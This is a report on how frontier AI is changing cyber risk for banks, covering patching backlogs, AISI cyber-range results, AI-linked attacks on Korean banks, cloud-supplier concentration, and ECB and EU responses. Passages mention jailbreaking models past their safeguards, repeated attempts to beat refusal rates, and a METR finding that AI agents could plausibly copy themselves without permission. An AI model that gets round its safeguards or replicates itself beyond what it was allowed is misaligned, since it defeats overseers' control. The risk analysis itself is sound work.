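Rushing out security updates can also cause harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and the ESRB cites estimates that it cost America's 500 largest companies more than $5 billion. The incident shows how much damage a bad update can do without any attacker, although CrowdStrike was not rushing to stop an AI-driven attack.

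Suppose a bank installs 100 patches a month and one in 500 causes an outage. It will have an outage about once every five months. If it has to install 500 patches a month, it will have about one outage a month. If it also tests them less carefully and the failure rate doubles, it will have about two a month, ten times the original rate. The Bank of England expects more patching, and more errors, even if defenders do well.

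### When discoveries outpace repairs

A bank that learns of 90 flaws a month and can repair 100 has no backlog. Suppose AI raises the number of new flaws to 150 a month. One bank keeps repairing 100 a month, while another starts at 100 and repairs five more each month than it did the month before.

| Flaws waiting for repair | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
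| Repairs stay at 100 a month | 300 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Repairs rise by five each month | 225 | 270 | 0 |

The second bank's backlog peaks at 275, and the bank clears it in month 21. But if discoveries also rose by five each month, the bank would never clear its backlog, which would grow as fast as the first bank's.

A long queue of unrepaired flaws is less dangerous if the bank repairs the worst ones first. But this works poorly if a large share of the flaws are serious, or if attackers can combine several minor ones, as the ESRB fears.

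The counts available in July suggested that discoveries had jumped:

- The 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported were spread across 281 open-source projects, an average of nearly six each.
- Palo Alto Networks found 75 security issues behind the 26 vulnerabilities in its May update, most of them by having frontier AI models scan its code.
- Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in a single month, about 20 times its normal rate.

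By November, major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave these figures at the launch of the agency's annual review (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

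These counts are partly good news, because the makers found the flaws and repaired them. But they don't show how dangerous each flaw was. Some repairs are also much harder than others. A bank can't update its payment system automatically overnight, as most people's browsers do.

It is unclear how long the surge will last. Old software contains a finite number of flaws, including some that testers missed for years, so discoveries may eventually slow as AI finds them. But programmers keep writing new software with new flaws. The Bank of England advises firms to plan for a lasting increase.

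### The Bank's three factors and three scenarios

The FPC did not predict whether attackers or defenders would gain more. It thought this would depend on how much further the models improve, how quickly malicious people get hold of them, and how quickly firms speed up their repairs.

Better models help both attackers and defenders, but the Bank thought attackers could gain an advantage if AI overcame the limits that still prevented reliable, fully autonomous attacks.

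Attackers had limited access to the strongest AI models in July because the developers kept the weights secret. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Keeping them secret let developers refuse users or block harmful requests. The Bank thought defenders might, for now, find frontier AI easier to use than attackers did.

It did not expect this to last. Attackers can trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, take over a trusted user's account or steal the weights. A given model also tends to get cheaper to run over time. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, and the Bank cited evidence that these models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones and that users could often remove their safeguards easily. On that estimate, criminals could get a rough equivalent of April's Mythos Preview between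 August and December.

Of these factors, firms have the most control over their own speed, but the Bank warned that access to a better model alone would not be enough.

The Bank combined the factors into three scenarios:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability | No rapid gain in attacking ability | Improves, but reliable autonomous attacks on well-defended targets remain out of reach | Improves rapidly, including at attacking |
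| Spread to attackers | Slow | Not specified | Fast, through leaks or open-weight models |
| Firms' adaptation | Fast enough | Good at large firms, uneven elsewhere | Too slow |
| Unrepaired flaws | Roughly stable | No rapid rise at most firms | Sharp rise |
| Main danger | Constant patching causes outages and uses up money and staff | Trouble at a shared supplier hits several firms at once | A system-wide event that disrupts payments, trading and settlement |

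The Bank did not say how likely each scenario was. In the worst one, firms might have to install patches before testing them, and suppliers might be unable to help all their customers at once. People could lose confidence in the financial system if nobody could tell how bad the damage was.

The ESRB was more definite than the Bank. It expects attackers to have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term and defenders to gain more in the long run, but it gives no dates for either period. Its near-term view is closer to the Bank's middle or worst scenario than to the best one.

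The two bodies may have differed partly because they had different defenders in mind. The Bank's examples were mostly software makers and security companies that already had access to the new models, while the ESRB was thinking largely of European banks, most of which lacked access.

### What the tests showed in July

METR, an independent research organisation, measures AI models by the length of software task they can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. In 2020 the best models could do tasks that took a person a few seconds, and by 2025 they could do tasks that took several hours. The Bank of England reported in July that the latest models could complete 16-hour tasks in about half of attempts.

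A 50% success rate is more useful to an attacker than to a bank. An attacker who makes three independent attempts has an 87.5% chance that at least one will work, and may lose little from the failures. A bank can't install three different repairs in its payment system and hope that one works.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking more directly. One of its puzzles required working out how a program functioned. GPT-5.5 solved it in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, while a human expert needed about 12 hours.

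AISI also builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether a model can take them over. The best known, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which the ESRB estimated would take a person 20 hours. Models from the end of 2025 completed about 11 steps (34%) on average. A later version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 in six out of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three out of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Mythos also completed a second range, which simulates an industrial control system, in three out of ten attempts.

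Both networks were small, and nobody was watching for intruders or trying to remove them. The Bank said the results did not show that AI could reliably attack well-defended organisations. However, AISI thought its tests might underestimate the models' abilities.

The Bank also took some reassurance from a May report by METR, which concluded that AI agents inside the leading developers could plausibly start running copies of themselves without permission, but could not do so robustly. The Bank saw this as a sign that the models still struggled to work reliably and secretly in difficult conditions. This is fairly weak evidence about cyberattacks, because METR was not testing hacking.

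The gap between simulations and real systems narrowed over the summer. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real-world systems during security tests, mostly using basic methods.

### AISI's hardest network

On 1 December AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its defences. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted way in. The models received a goal and had to work out the rest themselves.

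GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported. The five hours in the headline presumably refers to a fast run, because the median was longer:

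| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 |

These figures come from *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). Earlier in the year, BIS staff estimated the computing cost of a full attack with Mythos Preview at $5,000 to $10,000. The estimates come from different tests, but almost any criminal can afford a few hundred dollars.

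AISI listed several conditions that made the task easier than a real attack. It turned off the models' safeguards. Software on the network's computers looked for malicious activity, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the intrusion. AISI also switched off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons, and the systems lacked patches released since September. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

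The network was also small, with no real users, no cloud services and none of the old systems that accumulate in a large company. Cloud services might give a bank extra protection, but old systems would probably give an attacker more ways in. AISI also noted that the models might have done better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a person to guide them.

The result changed some of July's caveats more than others:

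| Caveat in July | Position in December |
|---|---|
| AISI's networks had weak defences | Outdated, although Zero Energy was small and lacked some protections |
| The networks had no active defenders | Still holds |
| Tests had not shown reliable, undetected attacks on well-defended real organisations | Still holds |
| The best models were costly to use at scale | Much weaker |
| Safeguards limited misuse | Still holds in part |

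OpenAI said that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made eight would have about an even chance of getting past the safeguards at least once. In practice the attempts would not be fully independent, and OpenAI also monitors high-risk accounts and might stop the attacker first.

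Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes another test, which used challenges on real software and hardware and showed clearer limits. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on easy tasks and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the most difficult, "elite" tasks.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level of cyber ability. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models one level lower. The NCSC responded to AISI's result the same day, saying in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI changed the risks for every organisation.

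### Attacks on financial firms since July

The clearest case is from South Korea, where a series of break-ins at banks and other financial firms came to light on 30 September. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, called the break-ins the first known example of AI agents hacking the financial sector. President Lee Jae Myung said more cautiously that there were signs attackers had used AI agents in at least some of them.

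An early count found that the AI-driven cyberattacks had affected seven financial firms and 68,000 people. By 14 October, the count had risen to 16 firms and about 100,000 personal records, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026). *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reported that Shinhan Bank lost data on about 25,000 people, while KB Kookmin Bank lost data on 119 customers and Hana Bank on 89. The stolen data included incomes and borrowing histories, which could help criminals commit fraud later.

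*Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike identified a possible attacker who spoke Chinese, wanted money and used widely available AI models from Chinese and American companies. If this is right, the attacker did not need the restricted models that worried the Bank and the ESRB in July, which supports the Bank's view that restricting the best models only buys time.

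The attacks provide less evidence about shrinking repair times. The attackers got in through peripheral systems such as websites for loan agents, and the security failures appeared ordinary, according to Pape (2026), in *AI-linked hacks hit Korean banks through loan-agent sites*. South Korean regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they reviewed, nearly a quarter. Better basic security might therefore have prevented much of the damage, as UK Finance had argued in July. But AI seems to have let attackers quickly find those weaknesses at many firms.

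In ESRB terms, this looks like a systematic risk that did not become systemic. The attacks hit many firms and exposed data, but they did not stop payments.

In November India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, warned that AI-assisted attackers were abusing trusted procedures at financial and technology firms to trigger unauthorised payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). Patching would do little against such an attack if the software worked as intended and the weakness lay in how the company approved payments.

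*US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* (Hale, 2026) does not show that the agents were attackers. Some customers may have given an AI assistant their passwords. But a bank that can't tell a customer's assistant from a thief's may have to block both.

In September, software makers were releasing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, Britain's NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks in several sectors since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses the attackers used were new, and the NCSC thought good basic security would have prevented nearly all the attacks.

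The tools behind the attacks the NCSC saw were also "noisy", meaning that defenders could easily detect them. But quieter attacks are less likely to appear in the agency's figures, and it warned that future tools might be harder to detect.

### How defenders could catch up

The best evidence that defenders have gained is that software makers have repaired so many flaws before attackers used them. In early November, experts had not seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discoveries. The rise that the NCSC reported later that month came from old, known weaknesses. But attackers may need more time, and Horne warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months.

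Dave Chismon, a senior technology officer at the NCSC, explained in September why defenders find it harder to hand work over to AI. An attacker's program has a clear signal of success, because it either gets in or doesn't, but a defender's program may have none, since a quiet week could mean that the defence worked or that nobody attacked.

Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. A failed attack may cost the attacker a few dollars, but a bad firewall rule can shut down part of a bank. Chismon therefore thought a person had to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it. He suggested that organisations start with safer uses, such as summarising information about threats, and judge other tasks partly by how easily someone could undo a mistake.

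The NCSC is building Cyber Shield, a system meant to use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon acknowledged that nobody had yet made such agents safe enough to act by themselves. Hana Bank's chief executive also promised AI-based security after the South Korean attacks, along with more money and staff.

The ESRB is optimistic about the long run because, it says, earlier technologies eventually helped defenders more than attackers. A stronger reason for optimism is that software makers can use AI to check programs before releasing them. If they fix a flaw at that stage, attackers can never exploit it and banks don't have to patch it.

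This will help most with new software. Banks will still have to find and repair the flaws in their older systems, and may have to replace some systems that their suppliers no longer support.

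## Does reliance on a few AI and cloud suppliers make shocks worse?

A large shared supplier may fail less often than a bank's own systems, but its failures can stop many banks at once. Banks already depend heavily on a few cloud companies. In October 2025 an outage at one of them disrupted three British high-street banks for hours, without endangering the financial system. Banks' dependence on AI developers is newer, and the first suppliers that Britain and the EU chose to oversee did not include specialists such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

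### Ten banks and one supplier

Suppose ten banks run separate systems, and each bank's systems fail on one day in a hundred, independently of the others. Then suppose all ten move to a single cloud company, which also fails on one day in a hundred.

| | Ten separate systems | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank is down | 3.65 days a year | 3.65 days a year |
| At least one bank is down | About 35 days a year | 3.65 days a year |
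| Three or more banks are down together | About once in 24 years | 3.65 days a year |
| All ten banks are down together | Practically never | 3.65 days a year |

The expected number of failures is the same in both cases. But the chance that all ten banks fail on a given day is one in a hundred with a shared supplier, compared with 0.01 to the power of ten, or one in 100 billion billion, with separate systems.

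An outage that hits ten banks at once does more harm than ten separate outages on different days. If one bank is down, many of its customers can pay with another bank's card, and other banks can wait a few hours for its payments. If all ten are down, a company may be unable to pay its staff even if it has accounts at several of them.

Real cases fall between the two columns. Banks with separate systems may still use some of the same software, and a cloud outage rarely affects every customer. Having more suppliers also makes it less likely that every bank is down at once. If five of the banks used one cloud company and five used another, all ten would be down only about once in 27 years, though five would be down on about seven days a year.

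EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Failures at suppliers and other outside organisations caused almost a third of them. But every affected firm files its own report, and the authorities note that one failure at a shared supplier can generate dozens. Suppose 97 internal failures hit one bank each, and three supplier failures hit 16 banks each. The banks would file 145 reports, and a third would be about supplier failures, even though suppliers caused only 3% of the failures. So the reported share is a better guide to how much disruption suppliers cause than to how often they fail.

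Two-thirds of the incidents caused little or no disruption to customers and transactions, and relatively few were cyberattacks. These figures are reassuring about ordinary breakdowns but are weaker evidence about AI-assisted attacks on suppliers, because they cover the year before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared.

### The layers beneath a bank

A bank that offers its customers an AI assistant might depend on:

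1. a software company that sells the assistant
2. an AI developer whose model writes the answers
3. a cloud company whose computers run the model
4. open-source components, which programmers can use for free, inside the other companies' products
5. electricity and telecoms networks

If each layer works 99.9% of the time and the layers fail independently, all five are working at the same time about 99.5% of the time. The assistant would be down for about 44 hours a year, compared with about nine hours if it depended on only one layer.

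A backup helps less if it depends on the same underlying supplier as the original. The bank could buy a second assistant from another software company, but if both companies use the same AI model, an outage at the model's developer would stop both assistants.

Two events in 2025 showed how failures in underlying infrastructure can affect finance. In April a power cut across Spain and Portugal disrupted financial firms of every kind. In February an outage at TARGET2, the euro area central banks' system for large payments, suspended payments and securities settlement for several hours. The outage showed that banks can depend on a single public system as well as on private companies.

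A bank may not know all the layers, because it has a contract with the software company but often not with that company's suppliers. If the software company switched to a different AI developer, the bank might not realise that it now depended on the same model as its competitors. Open-source components are even harder to trace, because a programmer can add one to a product without signing a contract or telling the people who wrote it.

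The ESRB calls the danger from suppliers further down the chain "nth-party risk". It says that how far an attack spread through a shared component would depend on how widely firms used that component. A little-known piece of free software could therefore matter more to the financial system than a large company that supplies only one bank.

### How trouble at a supplier could spread

Attackers could break into a supplier and use its access to reach its customers. A managed service provider, which runs other firms' computer systems, may be able to log in to dozens of banks, so attackers who took over its accounts might not need to break into each bank separately.

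A supplier might also shut down its service as a precaution. If it finds an intruder and doesn't know how far the intruder has got, stopping everything may be the right decision. But then all its customers lose the service, including those whose data and systems are safe. Banks could cause a similar outage by disconnecting from the supplier.

Repairs may be slow because every customer needs them at once. Suppose a supplier has 200 customers and enough engineers to restore ten a day. A customer that fails alone is back within a day, but if all 200 fail together, the last ones wait 20 days. Each bank may have planned sensibly for an outage of its own, but the supplier cannot help every bank at the same time.

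The Bank of England described these dangers in its middle scenario for AI-assisted attacks, in which large firms defend themselves well. It was particularly concerned about smaller shared suppliers, common software and sectors such as telecoms. Smaller suppliers may have less money for security than the banks they serve, and a bank's own defences cannot keep a supplier running.

### The CrowdStrike outage

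The best-known failure of widely shared software was the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024. Many large organisations use CrowdStrike's security software to detect intruders, and a faulty update made Windows computers crash and fail to restart. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of all those running Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update in about 80 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet installed it. Staff had to repair many of the others by hand, which took much longer.

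The outage cost large American companies billions of dollars, and the ESRB describes it as the largest operational incident in history. Financial markets fared better than airlines, which cancelled thousands of flights. Some bank employees could not log in to their computers, and the London Stock Exchange's news service temporarily stopped publishing company announcements, but trading on the exchange continued.

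A deliberate attack could be harder to deal with than the CrowdStrike outage. CrowdStrike knew what had gone wrong and told its customers how to fix it, and nobody was trying to disrupt the repairs. Attackers might hide what they had done, steal data and strike again during the repairs. The outage is therefore weak evidence that finance would cope as well with an attack.

### Amazon's outage in October 2025

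A failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, affected banks more directly. It lasted from 7:48 am to 10:20 pm British time on 20 October, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025).

The trouble began with DynamoDB, a database service that AWS runs in Northern Virginia. Programs find the database by looking up its address in an online directory. InfoQ (2025) explained that a hidden defect in the automated system managing these addresses stopped programs from finding it. Other AWS services used DynamoDB, so customers also had difficulty starting new virtual computers. A company could therefore have problems even if it had never chosen to use DynamoDB.

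The Amazon Web Services outage disrupted more than 1,000 companies worldwide (Gerace, 2025, *UK govt pressed on safeguards for financial firms after Amazon server outage*). In Britain, it hit Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, which restored their services after several hours (IET, *MPs question resilience of UK banking systems after AWS failure hits Lloyds*). All three belong to Lloyds Banking Group. A customer who kept accounts at both Lloyds and Halifax in case one failed would have had little protection that morning.

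Retail Banker International reported that ANZ customers in Australia also had problems on and off for much of the day. It said up to 25% of British consumers were affected, which presumably includes many who did not try to use their bank during the outage.

The outage shows how a fault in one American region can disrupt banks overseas. But the three British banks recovered the same day, which was too soon to show what people would do if they could not reach their money for a week, or whether they would lose confidence in banks that were still working.

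### The case for large suppliers

Banks' own systems also fail. In early 2025, failures in ageing systems at British banks including Barclays and HSBC disrupted payments for hundreds of thousands of customers, Retail Banker International reported. The Treasury Committee asked the nine largest banks and building societies to account for their IT failures over the previous two years, according to Slaughter and May's *Bank IT outages*.

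A cloud company can employ more security specialists than a small bank can afford, and it can protect thousands of customers by repairing a flaw in its own systems once. This advantage may grow as AI finds more flaws, because the largest technology companies were among the first to get access to the new cyber models. The Bank of England says some small firms that rely more on outside software have simpler systems to maintain, though they may struggle to keep up with their suppliers' repairs.

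Suppose the cloud company in the earlier example fails on one day in a thousand, while each bank's own systems would fail on one day in a hundred. Moving to the cloud company cuts each bank's expected downtime from 3.65 days a year to about nine hours. But all ten banks now go down together about once every three years, which would practically never have happened when each ran its own systems.

Each bank has good reason to choose a large supplier because it is more reliable, but the financial system may not be safer when many banks do so. A bank has little reason to consider the extra harm an outage would cause others when its competitors use the same supplier. Regulators therefore have to weigh the benefit of fewer outages against the harm of larger ones.

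A bank can reduce the danger by keeping a working copy of its services on a second cloud. If two suppliers each fail independently on one day in a thousand, both will be down on only one day in a million. But the bank has to pay for the second copy, keep it up to date and patch both copies. Putting half of its services on each cloud is cheaper but gives much less protection, because customers who need both halves will have trouble when either supplier fails.

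EU clearing houses, whose customers have few alternatives if one stops operating, are under pressure to use more cloud suppliers. Alexander (2026), in *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors*, reported that regulators and risk managers saw dependence on a few technology companies as an obstacle to resilience.

Switching suppliers during a crisis is also easier for one bank than for all of them at once. Retail Banker International put Amazon's share of the world cloud market at up to 30%, Microsoft's at about 20% and Google's at 13%. If all of Amazon's customers tried to move to Microsoft and Google, those two would have to nearly double their cloud businesses.

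### Relying on AI for defence

The Bank of England sees a new concentration risk even in its best scenario, in which defenders stay ahead of attackers. Defenders might do so by relying on a handful of AI developers to find flaws and help repair them. Banks would then have fewer unrepaired flaws but would depend more on those developers.

Suppose a bank learns of 150 flaws a month and can repair all of them with AI, but only 100 without it. Losing its AI model for a month would leave 50 flaws unrepaired. If most banks used the same model, their backlogs would all grow in the same month, and attackers would know when this was happening. Regulation, as well as technical failure, can make a model unavailable. In June, American export controls led Anthropic to switch off its newest models for all customers for more than two weeks.

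If a model tends to miss a certain kind of flaw, it will probably miss it at every bank that uses the model, and an attacker using a different model may find it. Checking important systems with a second model would help, as long as the two models don't make the same mistakes.

This danger still seems smaller than the danger of depending on the cloud. A bank that loses its AI model can keep taking payments, though its staff will repair flaws more slowly, whereas losing its cloud company may leave it unable to take payments at all. The difference will narrow if banks let AI run more of their everyday services.

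### Britain's critical third parties

The FPC has monitored this risk since 2017. In 2021 it concluded that growing reliance on a few suppliers could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw them more directly, according to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024). Parliament created the legal powers for this oversight in 2023, and the regulators' rules took effect in January 2025. Vixio's *MPs Press UK Treasury On Delays To Critical Third Parties Regime* reports that the Treasury had still not named any supplier by the day of the AWS outage, when the Treasury Committee wrote to ask why AWS was not covered.

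The Treasury announced its first four critical third parties on 10 July 2026, three days after the FPC stressed the need to put the regime into operation. They are British or European subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Google and Microsoft also sell AI services, but the list included no company that specialises in developing AI models, despite the Treasury Committee's recommendation.

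The Bank, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA have jointly overseen the four companies since 13 July. The companies must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during a major incident, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) says regulators can gather information, assess the companies' resilience, and make and enforce rules for them.

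This oversight covers only the systemic services that the companies provide to finance. Banks must still check their suppliers and plan for a supplier's failure. The oversight may make outages rarer or shorter, but it does not make banks less dependent on the same four companies. The Treasury can name more suppliers, and the law sets no limit on the number.

### The EU's register and overseers

The EU began by mapping which financial firms use which technology suppliers. Under DORA, each firm keeps a register of its contracts with these suppliers. One bank's register might show only that it uses a certain data company, but regulators who combine a hundred registers might find the same company in 80 of them, revealing a shared dependency that no single bank could have seen.

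The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets used these registers to choose which suppliers to oversee, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) lists the four things they considered:

- how much harm a large failure at the supplier could do to the system
- how important its customers are to the financial system
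- how heavily each part of the financial industry relies on it
- how easily customers could replace it

In November 2025 EU regulators designated 19 companies as critical technology providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, data centre operators, telecoms companies and specialist financial technology firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. The EU's list therefore covers a wider range of the suppliers that banks depend on than Britain's first list does.

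Each company has a lead overseer from one of the three authorities, as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains. The overseer can demand information, inspect the company and recommend changes. A company that rejects a recommendation must explain why, and the authorities can make its refusal public. As a last resort, financial firms can be made to stop using its services.

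Regulators seem unlikely to use this last power quickly against a large cloud company, because moving hundreds of banks to new suppliers could cause the kind of disruption that DORA is meant to prevent. Publicity and the threat of fines are probably more useful against a company that banks cannot easily leave.

The authorities planned to start with about 30 supervisors, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. That is fewer than two per company, though national regulators also contribute staff to the inspection teams.

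### Dependencies that regulators may miss

The ESRB warns that the registers may not fully cover suppliers further down the chain, essential underlying technology or open-source software. Some financial institutions do not have to keep a register. Regulators might, for example, see that 50 banks buy software from ten different companies without learning that eight of the ten use the same AI model.

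Official oversight also leaves a gap around smaller suppliers. It concentrates on companies whose failure would clearly threaten the financial system, but the Bank's middle scenario involves trouble at smaller shared suppliers. The Bank has asked how resilient regulators should expect important suppliers to be when they fall below the threshold for designation. A company that serves 30 small lenders might matter little in normal times but a great deal if attackers hit it and several other suppliers together.

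Morgan Lewis noted that some companies outside the EU's list could arguably meet the criteria, and that another global technology outage happened on the day the list came out. The firm suggested that overseers could reach suppliers further down the chain by examining how the 19 listed companies choose and manage their subcontractors.

Regulators may also have limited influence outside Europe. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported doubts about how much control the EU would have over American cloud companies, even though its Dora list includes some of their European subsidiaries. Britain has the same difficulty. It oversees Amazon's European cloud subsidiary, but the fault that hit Lloyds in 2025 began in Virginia.

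Britain and the EU signed an agreement in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing critical suppliers, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). This could help them compare what the same cloud company tells each of them, but it gives neither side power over the company's American parent.

EU officials said at a conference in Paris on 2 December that specialist AI developers were likely to meet DORA's criteria for designation in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. Their interest may be commercial, as Morgan Lewis expects designated suppliers to use official oversight to reassure customers. Companies can apply for designation themselves under DORA. By early December the authorities had set no date for adding an AI developer.

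## What regulators did, and whether it is enough

Regulators acted mainly on cyber risk. The ECB gave the euro area's largest banks a deadline for plans to defend against AI-driven attacks, while most other European authorities issued advice. These measures addressed the weaknesses that attackers have mostly used so far, but many banks had left those weaknesses unrepaired for years. The Bank of England and the ECB set no new limits on borrowing to buy AI shares or on lending to data centres.

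### The ECB's letter to large banks

The ECB directly supervises the euro area's "significant" banks and leaves most smaller ones to national authorities. Pape (2026) reported in *ECB tells banks* that the ECB's letter of 7 July also covered the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, and suggested that American regulators might eventually demand something similar.

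Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, signed the letter. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), she called AI-driven attacks a long-term change in the threat, though not an entirely new kind of risk. She asked each bank to submit an action plan by 31 October, with specific measures, dates, resources and the people responsible. Buch wanted the plans to cover:

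- protecting the systems that outsiders can reach, such as websites and remote connections
- finding and patching vulnerabilities faster and in larger numbers
- watching networks more closely for intruders, with help from AI
- checking that suppliers can keep up with faster patching
- replacing or shielding old systems that their makers no longer support
- practising recovery and sharing information about attacks with other banks

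The order in which a bank repairs flaws makes a large difference. Suppose a bank has 1,000 unrepaired flaws, 50 of them in systems that face the internet, and can repair 100 a month. If it starts with the exposed systems, it can repair all 50 in about two weeks. If it repairs flaws in random order, about 25 of the 50 will still be open after five months.

Buch also told banks to assume that attackers would get in. One defence is segmentation, or dividing a network so that an intruder cannot move freely around it. An intruder on one computer in an undivided network of 10,000 can try to reach the other 9,999. If the bank divides the network into 100 closed groups of 100, the intruder can try to reach only 99 others before having to break into another group.

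The ECB based its request on DORA, which banks already had to follow, and created no new rules. It told banks to deal promptly with problems that its inspectors and its 2024 cyber stress test had found. To ease their workload, it postponed its yearly questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider changes to some inspections. The postponement frees specialists who would otherwise spend the autumn answering the questionnaire, but the ECB will have to judge the banks' plans without the latest answers.

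### What happened to the plans

By 9 November the ECB was assessing the plans and intended to share good practices with the industry, according to its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for a meeting with euro area finance ministers. Comparing the plans could itself be useful, because only someone who had read them all would notice if 60 banks expected the same software company to send engineers in an emergency.

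Walker (2026) reported on 20 November, in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, that the ECB's latest yearly review found cyber and technology deficiencies at 92% of the banks it assessed, and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. The poor scores are harder to dismiss, since a single deficiency might be minor. The review doesn't show that the plans failed, because banks had only just submitted them.

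By then DORA had applied for almost two years, so a lack of rules was probably not the main problem. Banks may have lacked staff or money, or put off repairs because nothing had gone wrong yet. The ECB's follow-up therefore matters more than the letter. A bank can write a good plan in four months but may need several years to replace an old payment system.

The plans could also become outdated quickly. Sarah Breeden said the length of software task that AI can complete took roughly four months to double. A month after the deadline, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest test network. A plan for one particular model may already be out of date, but one that funds more staff and faster repairs should still be useful.

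### The European Supervisory Authorities

The ECB's deadline did not apply to insurers, investment funds or most small banks. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets cover these firms too. On 7 July, in ESMA's *The ESAs support ESRB warning on systemic cyber risks* (2026), they backed the ESRB's warning and urged firms to adapt their defences. They considered DORA and the AI Act a solid foundation but worried about the speed and scale of the new tools.

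They followed this on 31 July with a joint statement on preventing, detecting and managing attacks, which EIOPA's *ESA Statement on frontier AI models* (2026) summarises. The joint statement took account of the European Commission's Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence (ESMA, 2026) and called for a consistent supervisory approach across the financial industry.

The statement creates no new obligations, according to Linklaters' *EU supervisors suggest how financial firms should prevent detect and manage AI* (2026). The authorities suggested that firms update their lists of computer systems, search for more vulnerabilities, and rehearse a failure of several systems at once. They also wanted firms to set up monitoring for AI-assisted attacks "without delay".

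A common approach helps firms that work in several countries. An insurer with offices in six member states would waste effort if each supervisor wanted a different kind of test. But a small bank could ignore the suggestions without missing any deadline, and the ESRB had feared that small institutions would be the weakest part of the system.

The authorities also began asking critical technology suppliers how they find and fix vulnerabilities, and will use the answers to decide what to examine next. Questioning suppliers could protect small banks more than giving the banks further advice, because small banks depend on their suppliers to fix many vulnerabilities.

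### Sweden and Norway

Sweden is in the EU but does not use the euro, so the ECB's October deadline did not apply to its banks, except for some of their subsidiaries in euro area countries. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, and its financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen, made their own appeal.

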